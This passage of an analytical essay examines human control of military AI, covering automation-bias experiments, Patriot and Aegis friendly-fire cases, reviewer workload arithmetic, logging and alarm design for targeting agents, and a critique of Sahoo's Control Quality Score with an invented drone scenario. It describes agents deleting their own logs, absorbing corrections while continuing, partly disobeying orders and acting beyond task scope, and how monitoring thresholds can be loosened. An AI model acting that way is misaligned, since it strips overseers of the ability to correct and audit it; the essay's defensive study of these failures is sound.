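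DiNapoli also drops the requirement to intervene, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that would not meet it. He defines control as generally meaningful if a person keeps the "ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father who trusts his own child to stop at a road because he taught her to, but takes hold of the neighbour's child.

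This makes the standard easier for the United States to accept, and DiNapoli argues that American practice already largely meets it. But if enough testing can make up for having no human involved at the moment of attack, control differs little from judgement. The Red Cross doubts that human control during development and deployment can compensate for its absence when the weapon selects a target.

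The trade also depends on the test results still applying to the system in use. DiNapoli argues that people can understand a system through extensive testing even if they can't explain its inner workings, just as Kepler understood how the planets move before Newton explained why. That is a good argument for a fixed system, but a system that is updated every month may no longer behave as it did in testing. By DiNapoli's own logic, the operator should take on a larger share of the work after an update until testers have repeated the trials.

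The more practical difference is in scope. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, while DiNapoli would also apply his standard to the development and selection of targets, including software that only nominates them. He defends the standard's vagueness by pointing to other flexible legal standards, such as "feasible precautions" in the law of war and the "reasonable person" in injury cases. Courts have worked out what is reasonable over many injury cases, but they see very few targeting decisions, so armed forces would have to supply most of the detail themselves.

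### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on automation bias with 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

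Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. People with the least background in AI switched answers on an AI's advice an estimated 20% of the time. That rate rose to a peak of 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If so, a one-hour introduction to AI could leave reviewers more trusting of its advice than no introduction would.

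Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants also did little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. On average they identified 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given 2.5.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The trial totals behind these percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

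This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots were common.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the paper seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds, and AI advice came with about 44% of rounds, so they would have received advice in roughly 520 of the easier ones. The paper counts 516 trials, which is nearly all of them.

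The cadets paid attention to claims about testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Relying on such claims would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A misleading test report might therefore do more damage with careful officers than with careless ones, because the careless ones wouldn't have read it.

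### Advice from language models

Advice from a language model is harder to check than a verdict of "friend" or "enemy", because it comes as fluent prose with reasons attached. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which 758 management consultants took part, and using AI on tasks beyond its abilities lowered the quality of their judgement by 19 percentage points. The trial used GPT-4, and current models can do far more, but users still have no easy way to tell when a task is beyond the model.

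*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a smaller study in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers to 77 people. Participants who relied too much on the model often skipped understanding the task for themselves and copied whole paragraphs. They also accepted false information despite hesitating over it. If a reviewer's screen offers only "approve" and "reject", an officer who has similar doubts and is in a hurry will probably approve. An easy improvement would be to add a third choice, "could not verify", which would let the officer pass the case to a colleague without having to prove the agent wrong.

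### What survey experiments cannot show about combat

The people who took these surveys were not in danger, exhausted or responsible for a death, and no commander was waiting for their answers. Stress might make people rely more on the machine or ignore it when it is right, so the surveys' estimates could be too high or too low.

The aircraft experiment may also understate automation bias, because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, while many targeting systems could show the recommendation first. Nor could the experiment measure omissions, such as a reviewer failing to notice a school that the agent never mentioned.

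The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for a reviewer to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has read 2,000 correct reports in a row is therefore at much greater risk than a cadet on the tenth aircraft in the survey, even though the officer's agent is better.

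### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These were two of only 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense. Human approval did not prevent some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents. In those cases, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

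Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute this largely to how the Army had organised the work. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust the system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the crews had followed their training and that an Army research team recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they need.

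The Navy uses Aegis, a ship-based system with very similar automatic functions, and gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be malfunctioning. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels, reported a descending military one.

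The Navy's approach therefore did not prevent the deadlier disaster. A few accidents in different wars can't show which service had the safer policy. The manual also postdates the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. But the cases do show that a reviewer can fail either by accepting a wrong identification or by rejecting a correct one.

Sources also disagree about where the main fault lies. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes the real risks of military AI to how people use it and over-rely on it. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on earlier software choices by procurement officials and contractors, which it considers central to both the Patriot and the Vincennes accidents. The explanations are compatible, because bad software increases the number of errors a crew has to catch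 and bad training reduces the share it catches. But an inquiry that examines only the crew will leave the software unchanged.

### How many targets twenty people can check

Suppose a targeting cell has 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift a day. These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this calculation. Together the reviewers have

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day,

provided that nobody eats, rests or attends a briefing. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can complete 480 a day, or 240 if two people must check each case.

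| Nominations a day | Minutes available for each | Reviewers needed for one 30-minute check | Reviewers needed for two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 480 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 42 | 84 |
| 3,000 | 4.8 | 125 | 250 |

If an agent raises the number of nominations from 480 to 3,000 and total review time stays the same, the commander gets no more properly checked targets but many more mistakes. Suppose 5% of nominations are wrong, a 30-minute check catches 90% of these errors, and a 4.8-minute check catches 40%. Reviewers would then miss two or three of the 24 errors in 480 nominations, but 90 of the 150 errors in 3,000. That is an almost fortyfold increase in undetected errors from about six times as many nominations.

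The cell could insist on 30 minutes per nomination and let the rest wait. At 1,000 nominations a day, the queue would grow by 520 daily and reach 3,640 after a week. Many older entries would be out of date by then. For example, a family might have moved into a building that was empty when the agent nominated it. Nominations therefore need an expiry time.

Sorting the cases helps more. A three-minute look at all 1,000 nominations takes 3,000 minutes and leaves enough time for 380 full checks. On a busy day, however, staff may start treating the quick look as an approval. A rule that staff can reject a target after a quick look but never approve one would prevent this.

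These numbers are plausible, given the review times reported in Gaza and the number of targets in Iran. An inspector can also use such numbers to spot a problem without access to secret intelligence. The number of reviewers, the length of their shifts and the number of approvals are enough to work out the most time reviewers could have spent on each case.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

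An AI system may make fewer mistakes than a person. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that having a human in the loop sometimes works worse than having none, as with ship defences that have to react faster than a person can. It also warns that the illusion of control can distract from better solutions.

A reviewer can add errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 nominations and 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches 10 of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the 980 valid ones, or 49. That leaves 10 missed errors and 49 new ones, so if both kinds count equally, the review has raised the total from 20 to 59.

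Some errors do more harm than others, which the count does not reflect. In a planned campaign, the review has halved the number of wrongful attacks, and staff can resubmit most of the 49 valid targets the next day with better evidence. In missile defence, each of the 49 is an incoming missile that nobody shot down, so a reviewer with the same error rates would be disastrous. This is a good reason to require approval of each planned strike but only supervision of a ship's defences.

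Anyone who claims that AI reduces mistakes should compare the system alone, people alone, and people using the system. A model that beats an officer in a trial may still produce worse results once a tired officer has to review its output.

DiNapoli accepts that AI may come to apply the rules on distinction and proportionality more accurately than people do, but thinks that people have another role. In his example, an autonomous drone lawfully attacks a group of fighters with few civilians nearby, one block before the group would have reached an empty area. A person might have chosen to wait. The example shows that whether an attack is lawful and whether to attack now are separate questions. It doesn't prove that people are kinder, since engineers could program a drone to wait too and a commander in a hurry might not. A reviewer with only a few minutes will probably consider only whether the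 attack is lawful.

Another objection is that machines now process too much data for humans to control them. DiNapoli rightly replies that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument in the orchestra. But a conductor hears a wrong note immediately, while an officer who approves an attack on the wrong truck may never find out, and so may never learn from the mistake.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

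When an approved strike goes wrong, the person who approved it is the easiest one to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for blaming the operator when the whole system failed. DiNapoli illustrates it with the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, one station could take over the steering without another's agreement. No one who developed or introduced the system faced any known consequences.

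DiNapoli argues that under meaningful human control, responsibility goes to whoever controlled the part that failed. Suppose a commander sends a drone after a man in a blue hat and the drone kills a civilian instead. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander's instruction was too broad. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with its designers and testers. If it could not tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its users may be responsible.

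This is a fair way to divide responsibility, but the McCain case suggests that institutions don't do it unprompted. DiNapoli concedes that it depends on good records. Settling the division before deployment would help. The reviewer should answer for the checks that time and information allowed, and the commander should answer for the pace. A commander who allows 4.8 minutes for a 30-minute check has decided that most of the check will not happen. If a strike then kills the passengers on a bus, the inquiry should examine that decision as well as the reviewer's.

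### Caps, forced checks, planted errors and training

A cap limits the nominations entering the queue to the number that the reviewers on duty can properly check. For the cell of 20, the cap would be 480 a day, falling to 360 if five reviewers were ill. It protects the time available for each check but doesn't improve how reviewers use that time. Engineers can enforce the cap in software, but they can't as easily stop staff from listing a whole street as one nomination, so the rule has to define what counts as a single target.

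A forced independent check makes the reviewer look at the original evidence and record a judgement before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research on the general approach, which found that measures that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, although users tend to like them less. Complaints from reviewers are therefore not good evidence that the check is failing.

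Adding explanations is less promising. According to *Is That Clear?*, explanations can make people more willing to accept both right and wrong recommendations, whereas sources help them reject wrong answers from a language model. An officer would probably benefit more from a link to the dated image than from another paragraph of the agent's reasoning. General warnings seem to help little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a 2026 randomised trial in *Medical Education*, which found that warning people that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not work.

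Planted errors test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Suppose the cell adds ten false nominations a day, and over a week the reviewers catch 63 of the 70. Their true detection rate is probably between about 81% and 95%. Each reviewer will have seen only three or four of the planted errors, which is too few to judge anyone individually. The cell should use the results to adjust workloads and rest, and leave them out of performance reports. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

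In a targeting cell, planted errors are also physically dangerous, because a reviewer may approve one. Software has to remove every false nomination before the list reaches the strike planners, and someone has to test it as thoroughly as a stop command. Planting errors only at locations that no available weapon can reach would be safer still, though an alert reviewer might learn to recognise them.

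Training has the weakest direct evidence of these remedies, since the West Point results are consistent with a benefit but can't demonstrate one. The Patriot cases do suggest avoiding drills in which the machine is always right, because these teach a crew to agree with it. Exercises should instead include convincing errors and correct advice that looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, because people lose skills they don't use. An officer who hasn't identified a vehicle unaided for six months may no longer be able to tell when the agent has misidentified one.

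Breaks, unaided practice and planted errors all take time away from real cases. If each of the 20 reviewers has an hour of breaks and half an hour of unaided practice per shift, that uses 1,800 minutes a day. Ten planted errors use another 300. The remaining 12,300 minutes are enough for 410 proper checks, down from 480. On a day with 1,000 nominations, a commander will be tempted to recover the 70 lost checks by cancelling all three measures. The cell would then complete more checks for a while, but its reviewers would be more tired and it would have no way of measuring what they miss.

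## Monitoring agents during operations

An officer who approves the river-crossing agent's reports does not see what the agent does between them. It may move a drone a dozen times, search the database and abandon a line of inquiry before it reports again. Monitoring these actions requires a complete record of them, someone to watch that record and an agreed response when something looks wrong.

### What to record

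Suppose the agent reports a troop carrier that turns out to be a bus. To find out why, an investigator needs:

- the exact words of each instruction, who gave it and when
- the agent's reading of the instruction, which it should restate before acting
- every use of a tool, including requests that software blocked
- the images and database entries behind each report, with their dates, and any that the agent found but left out
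- each correction, and what the agent did differently afterwards
- each approval or refusal, with the officer's name and how long the report was open

The log must also record the model's version, permissions and alarm settings, and the name of anyone who changed them. Otherwise the investigator may study a different system from the one that made the mistake.

The agent must not be able to edit the logs used to monitor it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The directorate, which wrote the guidance with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies, recommends giving agents no write access to logs. A separate program between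 the agent and its tools should make the entries.

A log can be misleading even if nobody has altered it. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool and acts through the trusted agent that uses it, so the log entries look legitimate. Investigators must therefore be able to trace each action back to whoever requested it. The guidance also warns that agents produce very large logs with a lot of repetition. An officer with ten minutes won't read 4,000 lines of logs, so each report should link to the few dozen entries that led to it.

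The agent's restatement of its orders is the weakest evidence in the log, because a model can restate an order correctly and then do something else. When the restatement and the drone's movements disagree, investigators should trust the movements. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

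A log cannot record what the agent never looked for. If the agent searched only for lorries, the log will be complete but contain nothing about the ambulance. Davidovic objects that agents take over initiative and interpretation from people, and this gap in the log is how that problem affects monitoring. The brigade can partly make up for it by having an analyst watch a few random stretches of video that the agent did not use.

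The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The US National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, co-wrote it. The department also runs Agent Network, whose agents give commanders targeting options. The guidance is general and doesn't bind commanders, but its advice is hard to reconcile with using agents for targeting.

### Who watches, and what happens at an alarm

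Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so software has to do the initial monitoring. A duty officer can then respond to the alarms, while a monitoring cell outside the brigade looks for patterns over days or weeks. Australia's standard for government agencies recommends central oversight mechanisms called "control towers", according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. A central cell might notice that agents in four brigades began misidentifying the same lorry after an update. It would also be outside the local commander's authority. But it would know less about conditions on the road and need a working link to the brigade.

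The software has to check sequences of actions as well as single forbidden ones, as the Digital Transformation Agency, the Australian body responsible for the standard, recommends. For example, the river-crossing agent could look up a number plate, find the owner's address and fly a drone past the house. Each step might be within its permissions, but together they amount to following a person, which the brigade may have forbidden.

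The brigade should agree on its response to each alarm before the deployment. These are possible responses for the river-crossing agent:

| Alarm | What software does immediately | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to leave its area or use a forbidden tool | Blocks the action | The duty officer, with an engineer if it happens again |
| A report cites an image that is not in the log | Holds the report | The reviewing officer |
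| A drone acknowledges a correction but does not change course | Sends the drone to the holding point | The duty officer and an engineer |
| The log has a gap | Holds all reports | The monitoring cell |
| The model or its permissions change without approval | Suspends the agent | The brigade operations officer |
| A drone misses a scheduled contact | Limits the drone to actions that people can undo | The commander, in orders written before the mission |

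In each case, software can tighten the limits by itself, but only a person can loosen them. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends automatically cutting an agent's permissions after it behaves unexpectedly, and making agents stop and ask a person by default when they are uncertain.

A paused agent should be restarted only when set conditions are met. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests, and resumed most of its work around the start of October. A brigade can't stop watching a river for several weeks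 while its agent is paused, so it needs a fallback, such as flying the drones by hand or posting soldiers with binoculars.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires staff to monitor an AI system's performance and surroundings during use. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. But they need only monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which could mean every second or every quarter. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that this duty does not yet translate into concrete contract terms, so a supplier may not have to provide the data needed for monitoring.

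### Sahoo's six failures

Alarms like these are separate switches. In *The Controllability Trap*, published in March 2026, Sahoo proposes to measure human control continuously and combine the results into a single number, the Control Quality Score. The framework starts from six ways in which people can lose control of an agent:

1. Interpretive divergence: the agent understands an instruction differently from the person who gave it. "Watch the trucks" might become "follow the trucks".
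2. Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction, works it into its plan and carries on much as before.
3. Belief resistance: the agent has gathered so much evidence for its own conclusion that it gives the operator's too little weight.
4. Commitment irreversibility: many small, permitted actions add up to something that nobody can undo.
5. State divergence: during a long operation, the operator's picture of the agent goes out of date, until corrections based on it no longer make sense.
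6. Cascade severance: one compromised agent behaves oddly, the others become defensive and start to look odd themselves, and the operator loses control of the group.

Sahoo finds no equivalent of the first three in traditional automation, but they do have equivalents in people, such as when a soldier acknowledges an order and then does nothing differently. Armies have long experience of dealing with this in soldiers, but the career consequences that can deter a soldier don't apply to an agent.

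### Three pillars and five actors

Sahoo groups the safeguards into three pillars. Preventive governance makes failures less likely, detective governance measures the level of control during the mission, and corrective governance restores control or stops the agents safely.

Most of the preventive work happens before deployment. Testers give the agent realistic instructions, some accompanied by false intelligence or manipulated sensor data, and compare its interpretation with one that a panel of operators wrote beforehand. They also check that corrections work. A large correction, such as an order to abort, must produce at least 90% of the intended change in behaviour, and a moderate one at least 60%.

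During the mission, the monitoring system sends control probes, which are small, harmless instructions such as to turn a secondary sensor slightly. The agent must not be able to tell them from ordinary orders, or it might obey the probes and resist the orders that matter. If control fails, the operator can reset some or all of the agent's beliefs, or isolate the drones that no longer respond.

Developers build safeguards into the agent, procurement agencies verify them before buying it, and operational commanders run them during missions. National regulators set standards and audit compliance. International bodies establish norms and receive anonymised incident reports. This last role looks optimistic, since states that can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is are unlikely to share reports of losing control of one.

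### Six measures and one score

Each failure has a measure, which the system converts to a number from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Measure | Formula | Value used in the score | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment (*n*₁) | IAS = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ *d*(intended meaning, agent's reading), over *N* instructions | IAS | 0.7 |
| Correction impact (*n*₂) | CIR = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change | min(CIR ÷ target CIR, 1) | 0.6 |
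| Epistemic alignment (*n*₃) | EDI = largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key assessment | max(1 − EDI ÷ maximum EDI, 0) | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility remaining (*n*₄) | *I* = sum of the irreversibility scores of all actions so far | max(1 − *I* ÷ budget, 0) | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation freshness (*n*₅) | SF = time since the last confirmed checkpoint | max(1 − SF ÷ maximum SF, 0) | 0.5 |
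| Swarm coherence (*n*₆) | SCS = agents that answer the latest probe correctly and follow their last orders ÷ all agents | SCS | 0.7 |

In the first formula, *d* is the distance between two meanings, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). An action's irreversibility score also runs from 0 to 1. A database search scores 0, and sending an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. At a checkpoint, the agent summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments, and the operator confirms or corrects them.

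The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six values:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

It determines how much the agents may do.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | The mission continues under routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | The commander adds checkpoints and probes and actively reviews the dashboard |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | The agents may take only reversible actions, their budgets freeze, and they must synchronise before starting anything new |
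| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | The agents protect themselves and hold position, and a person must authorise each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agents return to base, hold position or power down |

Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent can't reason its way around them. Taking the lowest value is also sensible, because a drone that ignores corrections is out of control even if its last checkpoint was a minute ago.

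The individual measures are less convincing. Interpretive alignment is an average, so one complete misreading among 99 perfect readings still gives 0.99. It also requires a written record of what each instruction meant, which is unlikely to exist for an order given in a hurry. In a small group of eight drones, swarm coherence falls only to 0.875 if one drone ignores every order, so another measure is needed to detect the problem.

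Epistemic alignment measures agreement between the operator and the agent, not accuracy. If an operator is 20% confident that a truck is military and the agent is 90% confident, the gap is 0.7. With a maximum of 1, the score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, whichever of them is right. If the same outdated database entry has misled them both, the gap may be zero and the score perfect. The operator also has to enter a confidence figure for every key assessment. A busy operator could copy the agent's figures, and this automation bias would raise the score.

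The alerts don't match the response levels either. The score moves agents to restricted autonomy when any measure falls below 0.6, but the irreversibility alert comes only below 0.3. An agent with a budget of 5 is restricted after using just over 2. Its budget then freezes, so it would almost never reach 5, where it is supposed to stop and ask a person for permission to continue.

### Eight drones over a river

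Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones monitor a contested river crossing, with a checkpoint every 15 minutes. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5, and the group as a whole has a budget of 25. These figures are also invented, and Sahoo acknowledges that the six measures still need calibrating, so the example is not evidence that the framework works.

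| Minute | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ | *n*₅ | *n*₆ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

The mission begins normally, with a score of 0.92. At minute 23, an adversary introduces false sensor data that suggests an important target near the crossing. Three drones accept it, although the operator has not endorsed it. Epistemic alignment and the score both fall to 0.64. The commander increases the number of checkpoints and sends a probe to the three drones.

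At minute 28, the commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third, which has collected the most false evidence, acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones are now limited to reversible actions.

At minute 33, the commander orders a partial belief reset for the disobedient drone. Software returns the drone's disputed conclusions to a neutral starting point, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified. An audit traces the false data to a compromised sensor feed and flags that feed for all the drones. The score rises to 0.71. After a scheduled checkpoint at minute 45, it reaches 0.86, and normal operations resume.

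Any score below 0.6 triggers a mandatory review. In this case, the review finds that the sensor feed was the root cause and recommends stricter correction tests for that class of agent.

The belief reset is probably the most useful idea in the example. It removes the false evidence from the drone's memory, whereas an order to look elsewhere leaves it there, where it can distort the next plan. But the reset requires an operator who knows which sources to trust. If the operator had been misinformed, it would have removed accurate evidence instead.

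### Checking the arithmetic

Two of the figures don't follow from the formulas.

The first problem is that the correction measure at minute 28 seems to use a different target from the measures at the start and at minute 33. At minute 28, the drone made 40% of the intended change, so its correction ratio is 0.4, which gives the reported 0.67 only when divided by a target of 0.6. At the start and at minute 33, the measures equal the ratios (0.92 and 0.88), which implies a target of 1. Sahoo never states the target. The 0.6 may come from the pass mark for moderate corrections, but the formula has no provision for changing the target during a mission.

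With a constant target of 1, the correction measure at minute 28 is 0.40. This is the lowest measure, so the score is 0.40 instead of 0.58, and 0.40 is the bottom of restricted autonomy. If the drone had moved 39% of its sensor time instead of 40%, all eight drones would have had to hold position and wait for a person to authorise each action. Sahoo also states that the correction measure fell below its alert threshold of 0.6 at minute 28, which is true of 0.40 but not of 0.67.

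A constant target of 0.6 would leave the score at minute 28 unchanged but make the measure very lenient. A drone that carried out only half of every correction would score 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83, and the dashboard would show normal operations.

The other problem is that the final score of 0.86 isn't possible unless the irreversibility budget changes, because that score requires all six measures to be at least 0.86. At minute 33 the irreversibility measure is 0.71, which means that 1.45 of the budget of 5 has been used. The formula adds up every action since the start, so the total never falls, and the measure can't rise while the budget stays the same. The score therefore can't exceed 0.71 for the rest of the mission without a change to the budget, and the drones should remain under elevated monitoring.

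A table in Sahoo's appendix suggests an explanation, since it allows commanders to "authorize budget replenishment". But the formula has no term for replenishment, and the scenario doesn't mention any. To reach 0.86, the commander would have to write off at least 0.75 of the 1.45 already used or raise the budget from 5 to about 10.4, and neither change would undo any of the drones' actions.

Because the composite score is the minimum of the six measures, it would have been 0.58 at minute 28 even if the correction measure had been perfect. Sahoo is therefore wrong to say that the score reflects the compound effect of two failing measures. A commander who sees only the composite can't tell how many measures are failing, so the dashboard should display all six, as Sahoo proposes.

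### Who sets the thresholds

A careful revision could fix these errors quickly, but the framework has a problem that is harder to fix. In both cases, someone could improve the score without improving control. Lowering a target from 1 to 0.6 makes a drone that fails to follow commands look acceptable, and a larger budget makes a worrying 15 minutes look routine.

Under Sahoo's framework, procurement agencies set the pass marks for interpretation and correction, while commanders set the budgets and the frequency of checkpoints. Commanders know the mission, which is a good reason to give them this power. A budget that suits a quiet road may be far too small during an attack. But the commander also loses the view of the crossing when the drones enter restricted autonomy. That loss is immediate, while nobody will credit the commander for an accident that the restriction prevents.

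Suppliers can have the same power even if nobody decided to give it to them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that human oversight becomes fragile when a supplier controls a system's options, refusals and defaults. For example, if a supplier delivers the dashboard with a correction target of 0.6 and the brigade never changes it, the supplier's engineer has decided how much disobedience the army will tolerate.

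It would be better if someone outside the brigade set the targets and budgets before the mission, after hearing what the commander needs. The commander could still change them in an emergency, with a name and a reason recorded in the log, and the change would expire at the end of the shift. The dashboard would continue to show the score under the original settings beside the new one. At minute 45, it would show 0.86 under the new settings and at most 0.71 under the original ones, so anyone could see how much of the recovery came from the larger budget.

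Permanent changes need better evidence. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving an agent more independence only as its validated behaviour improves, with each increase subject to monitoring and audit. This is the right condition, but a month without alarms is weak evidence if someone raised the thresholds when the month began, so the record has to show how the agent behaved under the old settings.

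Some signs of loosened limits are easy to find in the log. For example, commanders may replenish the budget on most nights or change thresholds mainly during the busiest hours. Officers may acknowledge alarms within two seconds. The drones may also spend less time in restricted autonomy while the number of wrong reports stays the same.

JSP 936 accepts that ethical risks may sometimes require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and makes a designated senior officer responsible for ensuring that staff identify and manage the risks of these trade-offs. This at least gives the decision to someone more senior than the staff on duty. To do this, the officer needs to see the changes to the thresholds as well as the scores.

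### When communications fail

Lost contact should count as an alarm. A dashboard that keeps displaying the last values it received can still show 0.9 for a drone that has been out of contact for half an hour.

Sahoo's freshness measure prevents this, but its maximum is hard to choose. Suppose checkpoints are 15 minutes apart and the maximum is 30 minutes. The measure falls below 0.8 after six minutes and below 0.6 after twelve, so healthy drones would enter restricted autonomy shortly before every checkpoint. Keeping them in normal operations for the full 15 minutes requires a maximum of more than 75 minutes. But even at 75, a drone that has lost contact would enter restricted autonomy only after 30 minutes, minimal autonomy after 45 and a safe state after an hour.

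A separate rule partly closes this gap by limiting a drone that misses a checkpoint to reversible actions until it has synchronised again. The program that enforces the rule has to be separate from the agent and run on the drone, because a ground station can't restrict the drone over a jammed link.

Reversible actions can still cause harm. A drone that holds position uses up its battery, and one that turns its camera away for five minutes will miss any convoy that passes in that time, even though it can turn the camera back. JSP 936 calls for careful thought about whether a system should stop safely after a fault ("fail safe") or keep working despite it ("fail operational"). An armed drone that has lost contact should not start an attack that needs a person's approval, even if the target looks good.

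The log also has to survive a loss of contact. Each drone should store its entries on board and transmit them when the link returns, starting with corrections, blocked actions and reports. If the drone crashes, those entries may be lost, which is a reason to send a short summary at every checkpoint. The brigade should also hold any report from the silent period until an officer has compared it with the recovered log. The convoy may have gone by then, but until the log is checked, nobody knows what the agent was relying on.

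### Workload and false alarms

Monitoring takes people away from other work. If each of eight drones needs its own checkpoint every 15 minutes, the operator receives 32 summaries an hour. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 64 minutes, so one person couldn't keep up even in normal operations. Elevated monitoring adds checkpoints and probes, usually when the operator is busiest. The operator may also be reviewing reports, which can take a full shift by itself.

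The operator could confirm one summary for the whole group, which would save most of that time but make it easier to overlook a drone that differs from the rest. Sahoo acknowledges the workload problem and suggests research into using AI for routine monitoring. That would help with the volume of monitoring but bring back the problem of shared mistakes.

False alarms are a further burden, and taking the lowest of six measures produces more of them. Suppose that each measure falls below its threshold by mistake in 1% of readings, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error in a reading of all six is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. With one reading a minute, that makes about 28 false restrictions in an eight-hour shift. An enemy who understands the thresholds may also trigger restrictions on purpose. After a few nights of such restrictions, most commanders would want to loosen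 the limits, with some justification.

Requiring a low reading to last several minutes before the drones lose any freedom would remove many brief errors. It would also delay the response to real failures by as many minutes, so it suits surveillance better than weapons.

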